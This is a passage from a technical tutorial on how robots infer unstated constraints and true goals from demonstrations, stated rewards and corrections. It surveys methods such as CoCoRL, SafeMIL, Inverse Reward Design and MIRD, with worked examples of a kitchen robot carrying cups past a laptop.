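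If the learner can ban any combination of things, the rule that best fits the demonstrations always bans everything that nobody demonstrated. A robot following that rule can only repeat recorded routes, and if objects block them all, it has no permitted route left.

Scobee and Sastry avoid this extreme by adding one ban at a time. Their method stops when the next ban would raise the average log-probability of a demonstration by less than a threshold of 0.1. In the kitchen, banning the wide detour on the left raises that average by 0.21, so the method would still accept the ban. With 20 careful trips, however, the chance that nobody takes a wide detour falls below one in 10,000. Another remedy is to choose from a library of plausible rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes subtracting a penalty for the size of the set of bans. The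 designer must then choose the library or the size of the penalty.

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It correctly inferred several of the constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. For the same reason, cup deliveries can't reveal a rule about a part of the kitchen that no sensible delivery would pass through.

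They also applied the method to another group's recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The reward function came from earlier recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method inferred that something blocked the middle, but it also banned three unobstructed squares of floor. In the kitchen, this approach would require recording some deliveries before anyone puts a laptop on the counter.

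### Evidence from several tasks

Kim and colleagues reduce the false bans by using demonstrations of several tasks that share one rule. Their method needs the reward function for each task and repeats two steps:

1. For each task, train a policy that earns as much reward as it can while obeying the current candidate rule.
2. Choose a new candidate rule that charges the policies trained so far as much as possible, compared with what it charges the demonstrators.

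If J(π, c) is the total cost of a policy π under a candidate rule c, the second step chooses c to maximise Σ [J(π_k, c) − J(expert_k, c)] over the tasks k, minus a term that keeps the rule from changing too abruptly. The resulting rule assigns a high cost to places where the learner would go for reward but the demonstrators never go.

Suppose people also carry cups from the dishwasher to the table by the direct route, which passes 40 cm to the left of the laptop. These trips rule out the ban on passing there. If the direct route for a third task passes over the laptop and people still go around it, that strengthens the case for the laptop rule.

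Kim and colleagues tested whether unstated rules can be inferred from demonstrations, using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one carried a penalty that the learner couldn't see. Training on one task produced imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate rule for each task and combining them afterwards also failed. Training one rule on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

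The rule has to be the same across tasks. If people carry dry sponges over the laptop, a learner that can't distinguish a sponge from a cup of coffee can't infer a ban on carrying coffee over it. Kim and colleagues also show that identifying a rule exactly can take as many different expert policies as there are pairs of state and action. They settle for the weaker guarantee that, with enough tasks, policies based on the learned rule will on average be nearly as safe and successful as the demonstrators on new tasks of the same kind.

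### When the demonstrators' rewards are unknown

The inference so far depends on knowing what each second is worth to the demonstrator. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops this requirement. Its method, CoCoRL, describes each demonstrator's policy by its average total of each feature, such as seconds above the laptop and seconds per trip. It assumes that every rule is a limit on a weighted sum of these totals. If two policies stay within such a limit, any mixture of them does too. CoCoRL therefore treats every mixture of the demonstrators' policies as safe and looks for the one that is best for the new task.

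Suppose one careful person takes 12 seconds per trip and another takes 16, and neither passes over the laptop. Any mixture of their behaviors takes between 12 and 16 seconds and never passes over the laptop. It obeys every rule that both people obey, although the learner never finds out what the rules are. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of behaviors is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

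In random grid worlds with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells, CoCoRL consistently stayed within the limits, and its reward approached the best safe reward as it received more demonstrations. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which turn the shared rule into a penalty in the reward, all failed to learn safe policies, even though one of them knew the demonstrators' true rewards.

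In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right at a junction and then had to drive straight on. It kept to the constraints and reached a high reward with about 200 demonstrations. Sometimes the optimiser found no policy in the safe set, and the car stood still in front of the junction. The inverse reinforcement learning method mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. It did worse on the new task, probably because the penalty was the wrong size for the new reward.

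Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL can only recombine what people have already done, so it may do badly on a new task. In the kitchen, it would exclude a safe ten-second route because both careful people took at least twelve seconds. The driving result suggests that recombining can be enough when the demonstrations are varied. Which method is better probably depends on whether anyone can write down the demonstrators' rewards. A household can state the goal "cup on the shelf" but would struggle to put a number on each second saved.

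### Learning from recordings marked as unwanted

People can mark a few recordings as unwanted instead of collecting only safe demonstrations. Unlike the failures discussed earlier, these recordings reach the goal, but in a way that people object to. The learner also has a larger set of unmarked recordings, some good and some bad, but no rewards or costs for individual steps. It must work out what distinguishes the unwanted recordings.

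SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues published in 2023, trains a discriminator to tell marked steps from unmarked ones. Let *k* be how common a step is in the marked recordings relative to the unmarked ones, and α the share of unmarked behaviour that is unwanted. Bayes' rule then gives the weight of a step in the good part of the data:

weight = (1 − α · k) / (1 − α)

Suppose the eight trips that reached the shelf are unmarked, all trips are equally long, and the owner has marked some other crossings as unwanted. Three of the eight unmarked trips are crossings, so α is 3/8. A step above the laptop has k = 8/3 and therefore a weight of 0. Closing the gripper is equally common in both sets, so its weight is 1. The outward step of a detour never occurs in the marked set, so its weight is 1.6. If the designer instead sets α to 0.2, the step above the laptop has a weight of 0.58. SafeDICE then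 estimates where each step leads and clones the recordings with the resulting weights.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) instead fits a cost model, a network that gives every step a cost between 0 and 1. The marked recordings should have higher total costs than the unmarked ones, but some unmarked recordings are just as bad, so comparing single recordings is unreliable and SafeMIL compares groups. A trip drawn at random from the eight unmarked ones is careful 62.5% of the time, but a group of four contains at least one careful trip 98% of the time. SafeMIL trains the network with T-REX's ranking loss, so that marked groups get a higher average total cost than unmarked ones. It then clones the unmarked recordings, weighting each by exp(−cost/0.5). If a detour has an estimated cost of 0.2 and a crossing 2, their weights are 0.67 and 0.018, so crossings drop from 37.5% of the training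 weight to 1.6%.

Burnwal and colleagues used 50 marked and 200 unmarked recordings for each of six simulated tasks. In three, a robot had to run or swim as fast as possible under a speed limit. In the others, it had to move around without touching hazards. The table shows how much more cost per episode each method incurred than a reference learner that could see the true rewards and costs:

| Task | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | Cloning weighted by a T-REX reward | SafeMIL |
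|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Four-legged runner | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circling within boundaries | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Reaching a series of goals | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was clearly safer on the three speed-limit tasks, with at most 5% less reward than plain cloning. It was also safer on the goal-reaching task, but earned 14% less reward. On the circling task, it incurred eight times as much extra cost as the T-REX version. On the button task, every method incurred less cost than the reference learner, and SafeMIL had no advantage.

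Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, extend the cost model to unmarked recordings that range from harmless to very bad. OSIL also trains the network to represent steps from the same short stretch of a recording in similar ways. It then estimates the long-run cost Q_c of each action and trains the policy with the loss:

−log π(a | s) + λ · Q_c(s₀, π(s₀))

The second term penalises high-cost choices at the starting state s₀, so the policy can choose actions that weren't recorded instead of only reweighting those that were. The weight λ rises when the policy's choices appear to have a higher cost than the recorded ones.

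On the same six tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best method it was compared with, but the comparison left out SafeMIL. Burnwal and colleagues suggest that SafeDICE did poorly because it expects every unmarked recording to be either clean or bad. This can't be the whole explanation, because SafeDICE also did poorly in the SafeMIL tests, where the unmarked data came only from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the recordings. *DexDICE* (2026) reports an exploratory comparison in which SafeDICE broke the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks, and attributes this to marked recordings that included too few kinds of unsafe behaviour.

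OSIL also depends on what the marked recordings cover. On the circling task, its safety declined gradually as the number of marked recordings fell from 50 to 5, though it still did better than the alternatives. A robot given a few marked recordings of crossing a laptop, for example, may learn nothing about the tablet beside it.

### When a supposedly safe demonstration is unsafe

The methods that learn from safe demonstrations can work when the demonstrators are unskilled. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to their expert's actions, the learned policy was as safe as the expert and earned more reward, although the inferred rule was not exactly right. CoCoRL's safety guarantee also holds for demonstrators who do the task badly, as long as they do it safely.

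Unsafe demonstrators cause a different problem. For a single task, Kim and colleagues set the cost limit to the demonstrators' average, as Shao and colleagues do, so the robot may cross the laptop as often as the demonstrators did. Kim and colleagues' version for several tasks considers only rules that the demonstrators obey on average in every task. If a candidate rule assigns a cost of 1 to each moment above the laptop and 0 elsewhere, a single crossing by a demonstrator eliminates it.

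If a third person takes 8 seconds per trip and spends 2 of them above the laptop, CoCoRL includes that behaviour in its safe set, and a robot told to hurry would cross above the laptop on every trip. Lindner and colleagues say a main limitation of CoCoRL is that it assumes the demonstrations are safe.

The methods that use marked recordings are designed for unmarked data that includes unsafe behaviour, so a few crossings there do little harm, but the methods are vulnerable to errors in the marked set. When 20% of OSIL's marked recordings were ordinary ones, it still beat the alternatives on the circling task, but its performance fell as the share of errors rose towards 50%. In another test, the marked recordings were both unsafe and bad at the task, and the unmarked ones were of every kind. No method learned a safe policy, which Burnwal and colleagues attribute to too little unsafe behaviour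 in the few marked recordings. A mixture of faults can also mislead a learner. If every marked trip crosses the laptop and also drops the cup, a robot could learn that only the dropping was wrong.

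## When does a conflict show that the stated goal is wrong?

Five of the ten cup demonstrators took a slower route than the stated goal required. Most methods for inferring rules treat such behaviour as evidence of a missing rule and assume the goal is correct. But people who write goals make mistakes too, and a learner that always makes this assumption will attribute every mismatch to the demonstrators.

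### Four explanations for one mismatch

Suppose the stated goal is a cup on the shelf, and people keep leaving cups on the counter. At least four explanations fit, and each predicts that something different would change what people do:

| Explanation | In the kitchen | What would get cups onto a shelf |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrators were careless | They forgot to finish the job | A reminder |
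| They couldn't do it | The shelf is too high for them | A lower shelf |
| They acted on something nobody stated | The paint on the shelf is wet | Waiting until it dries |
| The goal is badly stated | The owner wants cups on the counter and wrote "shelf" by mistake | None of these |

Only the last explanation gives the learner a reason to drop the goal. If the paint is wet, the goal is right but incomplete.

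Badly stated goals are common enough to take seriously. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed their reward functions. Researchers behind eight publications described their process, and all had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the system drove well enough. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts the resulting mistakes into wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope. Not every mistake does harm. In a traffic simulation, training with too small a penalty on lane changes made an agent do badly by the true reward, but training with too small a penalty on acceleration did not.

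### A written reward as evidence

A designer who tunes a reward until the behaviour looks right has tested it only in certain situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in those situations. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally will drive through any lava it meets.

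Their model applies the noisily rational formula to the act of writing a reward:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w · φ̃)

Here w̃ is the set of weights that the designer wrote, *w* is the set she really holds, and *M* is the environment she had in mind. φ̃ is the average total of each feature when a robot follows w̃ in *M*, so w · φ̃ is how much she truly values the behaviour that her written reward produces there. β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

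P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums exp(β · w · φ) over all the rewards she could have written. Without it, weights that rate every behaviour highly would always score highest.

Alice's environment contains no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero. Every weight on lava then explains her choice equally well, so reading her reward leaves the robot as unsure about lava as it was before.

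We can use the same reasoning to tell when an omission counts as evidence. Suppose β = 1 and the kitchen robot's designer can write either "to the shelf, as fast as possible" or "to the shelf, but go around the laptop". Passing over the laptop saves time worth 1 unit, but loses 3 units if the designer cares about the laptop.

- **The designer tests the robot in a kitchen with a laptop.** One who minds writes the fast version with probability exp(−2)/(exp(−2) + 1) = 12%, and one who doesn't mind writes it with probability 73%. If the two kinds of designer were equally likely at first, the fast version makes it 86% likely that this one doesn't mind.
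- **The designer tests it in a kitchen without one.** Both versions produce the same behaviour, so both kinds of designer write the fast version half the time. The odds stay even.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They combined the inference with a cautious planner, which the next section covers. When the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw sensor readings and no lava feature. All the methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labeled lava as the target. No person wrote these rewards. The model also assumes that designers make random errors, so it would not fit a designer who always forgets the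 same kind of thing.

One of their approximations puts goals and demonstrations on the same scale. The robot works out what the written reward would make it do in the designer's environment, treats that behaviour as β recorded demonstrations, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on them. A goal with β = 20 therefore counts as 20 imaginary demonstrations. If the designer had a laptop-free kitchen in mind, even a few real recordings from a kitchen with a laptop add information about laptops that the 20 imaginary ones lack.

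### Counting cups

Suppose that, before seeing any demonstration, the learner gives a probability of 0.95 to the stated goal, the shelf, and 0.05 to the possibility that the owner meant the counter. Demonstrators leave a cup on the counter 90% of the time if the counter is the right goal, and 20% of the time even if the shelf is.

Each cup on the counter multiplies the odds in favour of the shelf by 0.2/0.9, or 2/9. Each cup on the shelf multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. The starting odds are 19 to 1, so after ten trips with *n* cups on the counter:

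odds for the shelf = 19 · (2/9)ⁿ · 8¹⁰⁻ⁿ

| Cups on the counter | Odds for the stated goal | Probability of the stated goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 16 million to 1 | almost 100% |
| 5 | 337 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 9.4 to 1 | 90% |
| 7 | 0.26 to 1 | 21% |
| 8 | 0.007 to 1 | 0.7% |

The two misses among the ten original demonstrations are therefore no reason to doubt that the shelf is the goal, since a 20% failure rate predicts two misses in ten.

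The answer changes between six and seven cups on the counter because moving one cup there from the shelf divides the odds by 36. The prior has a smaller effect. Prior odds of 19 to 1 count for less than two cups on the shelf, and raising the prior to 0.99 raises the probability at seven cups to only 58%.

The assumed failure rate matters much more. If these demonstrators carelessly miss the shelf half the time, the stated goal still has an 81% probability of being right after eight cups end up on the counter. The calculation also treats the ten trips as independent, which they aren't if everyone followed the same mistaken instruction sheet.

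### A shelf that nobody could reach

Suppose the learner also considers that the owner wants cups on the shelf but the shelf is too high for the demonstrators, who then leave 90% of cups on the counter. Split the prior for the stated goal into 0.90 for a shelf within reach and 0.05 for one out of reach, and keep 0.05 for the counter. After eight cups on the counter, the probabilities are:

- shelf within reach: 0.3%
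- shelf out of reach: 49.8%
- counter: 49.8%

The stated goal's probability has risen from under 1% to about 50%, although the recordings haven't changed. A hundred more trips in the same kitchen wouldn't help distinguish the last two hypotheses, because both predict the same counts, so the prior would still determine their relative odds.

A learner that leaves out this possibility is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* and find that different versions of it distort the inferred reward in different ways. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that none of the standard models of a demonstrator is robust to related errors about how actions change the world, such as assuming that anyone who lifts a cup can get it onto the shelf.

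Adding a lower shelf would help distinguish the two hypotheses. People who wanted the shelf should use it 80% of the time, and people who want the counter only 10%. Each cup on the lower shelf multiplies the odds for "out of reach" by 8, so three cups make them 512 to 1. Each cup left on the counter multiplies the odds for the counter by 4.5. The existing recordings may also help if they include arm movements, because someone who reaches for the shelf, fails and gives up probably wanted the shelf. The children in Meltzoff's experiment seem to have used this kind of evidence.

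The learner can also show the owner two outcomes and ask which is preferable. This is better than repeating the original question, which may only repeat the original mistake. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a person's preferences between sets of trajectories agree with those implied by a written reward. It warns that the result can mislead if the person's answers don't reflect what they really think.

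### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

The lower shelf is informative only because the learner assumes that people who want a cup on a shelf, and can put it there, usually do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; presented at NeurIPS 2018) shows that some assumption of this type is unavoidable.

A person can be described as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns what the person wants into what the person does. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. If the learner may choose any planner, every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour. This holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further experiments would not help. A robot that acts on an inferred reward cannot rule out a loss of at least half the greatest possible loss.

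The usual answer to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they happen to do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the best immediate action.
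- The person has the opposite reward and always picks the worst action.

A sensible explanation of someone's behavior has an opposite that is about equally simple and fits the same behavior. Someone who leaves cups on the counter may want them there and act reasonably, or may want them anywhere else and reliably do the opposite of what would achieve that.

Their poker example is less far-fetched. Alice holds a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and thinks, given the cards, that he is unlikely to have four tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks, given his confidence, that he does have them. These aims are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

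Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out what others want all the time and often agree with each other. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. For example, anyone who knew Alice would watch how she plays when she can see Bob's cards, and would assume that she acts sensibly then.

In a kitchen, these assumptions can be quite weak. To exclude the mirror image, the learner need only assume that people get what they want more often than they would if they were trying to avoid it. The cup calculation included this assumption, since it gave zero prior probability to people who do the opposite of what they want. Such calculations can still be useful, but the result means that the learner's conclusion about the goal depends partly on what its designer assumed about people.

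Those assumptions may have to be quite accurate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, under the noisily rational model, a wrong β doesn't change the inferred ranking of policies, but any other error in the model does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

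Irrational behaviour can even help a learner that models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person choosing whether to go near a hole with a reward on each side. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't infer anything about the rewards from that choice. The learner can infer which reward is larger from watching an optimist, who takes the risk and heads for it.

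### Which goals remain possible

A limit on how badly each demonstrator does is a weaker assumption than a full model of how people err. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask which reward functions are still possible when nobody in the data acted optimally. For each demonstrator *k*, someone declares a bound ε_k, and a reward function stays on the list only if:

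(best possible total under R) − (demonstrator k's total under R) ≤ ε_k

The list can only shrink as demonstrators are added, and a reward function has to satisfy every bound to stay on it.

Suppose a cup in the right place is worth 1, and one demonstrator leaves eight cups in ten on the counter and puts the other two on the shelf. If the goal is the shelf, this person falls an average of 0.8 per cup short of the best possible result. If the goal is the counter, the shortfall is 0.2. A declared bound of 0.3 on this shortfall rules out the shelf, while a bound of 0.8 allows both goals. When the stated goal is ruled out, either the goal or one of the bounds is wrong. Someone who can't reach the shelf would need a generous bound, so the owner still has to know about that difficulty to set the bound correctly.

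Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the list of candidate reward functions can narrow to the right ones in two cases. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. In the second, the demonstrators are all poor overall but good at different things, so together they rule out every wrong candidate.

They tested the second case in a grid world with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. They measured error as the gap, under the inferred reward, between the truly best policy and the policy that scored highest. This error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. The error of a noisily rational model fitted to the pooled demonstrations barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the model gives high reward to whatever people do often. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic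 tools and made dummy calls to the others. A small language model trained with the new method preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The noisily rational version averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

The method's weak point is its bounds, which may be unknown. In the grid world, every demonstrator had the same known bound. When the bounds are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. To avoid reward functions that value everything equally, they choose the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse.

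### When no candidate goal fits

All these methods choose among goals already on the learner's list. If the right goal is missing, Bayes' rule still favours the wrong goal that fits best. The fitted value of β can reveal that the right goal is missing.

Suppose the shelf is the only goal the learner considers. When eight cups in ten reach it, the best fit is β · Δ = ln(8/2) = 1.39, where Δ is the extra reward for the shelf. With six cups, the fit drops to 0.41. With five or fewer it is 0, since β can't be negative, and the demonstrators appear to be acting at random. But if eight of the ten cups are on the counter, adding the counter to the learner's list gives a fit of 1.39 for that goal. A low β can therefore mean that the people were careless or that their actual goal was missing from the learner's list.

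Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use β as a warning of this kind. Their robot estimates β together with the weights θ on the features it knows about:

P(θ, β | τ) ∝ P(τ | θ, β) · P(θ, β)

Only the product of β and the weights θ affects the prediction, so the length of θ is fixed at 1 to make values of β comparable. If some θ explains a demonstration well, the probability concentrates on that θ at a high β. If none does, the probability spreads over all the candidates at the lowest β, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

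Twelve people guided a real robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot knew three features: how efficient the movement was, how close the cup was to the table, and how close it was to the laptop. The experiment varied what the people were asked to do:

- **Keep away from the laptop.** Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct answer with a high β. The other two came too close to the laptop, which pulled down the estimate for the whole group.
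- **Keep away from your own body.** The robot had no feature for this, and β was low for every candidate, as it should be.
- **Keep away from your own body, from another starting position.** Some paths happened to avoid the laptop as well. The robot concluded from these, with high confidence, that the laptop was the concern.
- **Keep close to the table.** People lowered the cup gradually, but the best path by the robot's formula went straight down and then across. One demonstration was not enough to identify the goal, though all 12 together were.

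The method also works for corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves. The estimate is:

β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here *u* is the person's push, *u** is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, *k* is the number of directions in which a push can act, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose the robot knows only about height above the table. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has a squared size of 25, while a push of 3 units down, with a squared size of 9, would have changed the height just as much. The large difference gives a low β, which suggests that the person was trying to change something other than height.

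In a study with 12 more people, a robot carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and on half the tasks it had no feature for what the person was correcting. A robot with a fixed β used every push to update the features it did have, so when someone turned the cup upright, it could change what it had learned about height. On the tasks with a missing feature, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the behaviour people wanted, and participants reported less unwanted learning. On the other tasks, the two performed alike. Estimating β reduces unwanted learning, but it doesn't teach the robot what the person meant, because the robot largely ignores a push that its features can't explain.

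Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for ordinary noise, especially when it has many candidate goals and few demonstrations. Comparing the circumstances of the demonstrations can help tell the two apart. Suppose the recordings show that all five trips made when the shelf's paint was wet ended on the counter, and all five made when it was dry ended on the shelf. The ten trips together give a β of 0, but the shelf goal explains every trip made when the paint was dry.

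## How should a learner act while it cannot tell which signal is wrong?

A learner can have good evidence that the stated goal and the demonstrations conflict, but may have to act before anyone can tell it which is wrong. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat more healthily and give in to cake in weak moments. A method will be confident that she prefers toast if it learns from her words, or cake if it learns from her choices.

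### Why multiplying the evidence fails

The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods:

P(w | words, choices) ∝ P(w) · P(words | w) · P(choices | w)

Here *w* is the set of reward weights. The formula is right if the models of Alice's speech and of her choices are both right, and if the two are independent once her wishes are known. If either model is wrong, every candidate reward makes at least one piece of evidence very unlikely. All the products are then tiny, and Bayes' rule rescales them to add up to 1, which hides how badly every candidate fits. Suppose the three dishes start out equally likely:

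| What Alice wants | Probability of her words | Probability of her choices | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 15.5% |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 15.5% |
| Pasta | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 69% |

The learner concludes that Alice wants pasta, which she neither asked for nor ate. The result also depends on very small probabilities that nobody can estimate well. If a cake lover would ask for toast with probability 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the learner's probability that Alice wants cake rises from 15.5% to 65%.

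Another common method treats each source's weights as the true weights plus random noise. Suppose the stated goal gives passing over the laptop a weight of 0, the demonstrations imply −5, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1. The combined estimate is −2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Both sources are 3.5 of these smaller standard deviations from the estimate, so the learner is almost certain that both are wrong. It would be just as confident in its estimate if the sources had agreed, because the estimate's standard deviation depends only on the assumed noise.

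A designer can favour one source by assuming it has less noise. Assuming a standard deviation of 2 for the stated goal's noise moves the estimate to −4, but the learner is still much more confident than the disagreement justifies.

### Four requirements for a combined belief

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the learner to become less certain when its sources conflict. They assume that it will act on its belief while it can still learn more, and list four properties the belief should have:

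- It should allow for separate mistakes about each feature. The stated goal may be right about the shelf and wrong about the laptop, while the demonstrations are the reverse. The right reward then takes one weight from each source.
- It should include trade-offs between the two sources. Suppose Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, and the choices are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Any of the four could be the best compromise.
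- It should be informative where the sources agree. If both rewards lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, it shouldn't have to ask about soap.
- It should give similar weight to the behaviour that each source recommends, so that one source doesn't dominate because its numbers are larger.

Allowing for separate mistakes conflicts with being informative. The more possible mistakes the learner allows for, the less it can conclude from agreement.

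### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines the behaviour that the two rewards produce instead of the rewards' numbers. It borrows from Inverse Reward Design the idea that a written reward is evidence of good behaviour in the environment its designer had in mind. To draw one reward from the combined belief, MIRD takes three steps:

1. Draw a random proportion *b* between 0 and 1.
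2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from a noisily rational agent that follows the first reward with probability *b* and the second otherwise.
3. Run inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set to find a single reward that explains the mixture.

Repeating this with new proportions gives a distribution over rewards.

Suppose the stated reward leads the kitchen robot straight over the laptop, and the reward inferred from the careful demonstrators leads it around. If 30% of the simulated trips follow the stated reward and the rest follow the inferred one, MIRD finds a reward under which a noisily rational robot crosses over the laptop 30% of the time. Both input rewards lead the robot to put the cup on the shelf, so every reward in MIRD's result does too.

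Adding the two rewards doesn't preserve this kind of agreement. Suppose one reward measures only speed and the other only distance from the laptop. Route A scores 1 for speed and 0 for distance, route B scores 0 and 1, and both keep the cup upright. Route C scores 0.9 on each but tips the cup. A learner that maximizes the sum chooses route C, with 1.8 points against 1 for each of the others, although maximizing either reward alone would have kept the cup upright.

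Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that no reward in MIRD's result leads to worse behaviour, judged by the true reward, than the worse of the two inputs does. Suppose the owner values a detour at 10 and a crossing at −50. If a reward leads the learner to cross 30% of the time and detour otherwise, the learner's behaviour is worth 0.3 × (−50) + 0.7 × 10 = −8 on average. No reward in the result can lead to behaviour worth less than −50.

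This guarantee is modest, since a robot that flipped a coin to decide which input to follow would have the same lower limit. If both inputs lead the robot over the laptop, so does every reward in the result. The proof also covers only the environment used for the simulations and a robot that chooses actions with the same amount of noise. Still, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that no method for combining the rewards can guarantee more, and a learner that can't tell which input is worse has little basis for a stronger guarantee.

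### Making dough keeps both dishes possible

To test these beliefs, they used a rule for acting that avoids closing off options, adapted from work by Turner and colleagues:

impact(a) = average over rewards of max(Q(wait) − Q(a), 0)

score(a) = Q(a) − λ · impact(a)

The impact of an action is how much worse it leaves the robot's prospects than waiting would, averaged over the rewards the robot thinks possible. The robot takes the action with the highest score. Because the penalty applies only to the next action, not the whole plan, the robot can start a plan that would have large effects and stop before the step that rules out an option.

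In the experiments, a robot in a small grid world could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into either cake or avocado toast. None of these steps was reversible. In one test, one reward gave 3 points for cake and the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. In another, both rewards favoured cake. These are the results for six of the seven methods they compared:

| How the learner combined the rewards | Rewards disagree | Rewards agree on cake |
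|---|---|---|
| Added them | Made cake or toast | Made cake |
| Assumed true weights plus noise | Kept the flour | Didn't make cake |
| Blended the weights in random proportions | Made dough | Made cake |
| Took each weight from either reward at random | Kept the flour | Made cake |
| MIRD | Made dough | Made cake |
| MIRD-IF | Kept the flour | Made cake |

The variant MIRD-IF simulates behaviour from every mixture of the two rewards' individual weights. One mixture takes the zero for cake from one reward and the zero for toast from the other, so only pasta has value and the robot keeps the flour. Keeping the flour is right if each source may be wrong about any dish, but if at least one source is right overall, making dough is better because it is a step towards either cake or toast. The choice of method therefore depends on what kind of mistake the designer expects.

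The noise method didn't make cake even when both rewards favoured it. Its estimate of the weight on cake was 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake.

In another test, one reward gave 1 point for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. The robot that added the two rewards always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor a reward just because its number was larger, but they sometimes did nothing instead of making dough, because the inferred reward could give dough a negative weight.

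These are toy experiments with five runs each. MIRD needs a complete list of states, known dynamics, and a reward that is a weighted sum of features. It also needs a full run of inverse reinforcement learning for every reward it samples, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues say could take too much computation in realistic settings. MIRD doesn't appear to have had a larger test since 2021.

Two later papers propose other ways to be cautious. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the score of actions on which several value estimates, or several human raters, disagree. It assumes that the disagreement limits the error in a reward, which fails if all the estimates or raters make the same mistake. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes maximising the person's influence over what happens, without working out their goal,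 and tests this in a cooperative cooking game. A kitchen robot that worked this way might leave the cup within the owner's reach.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

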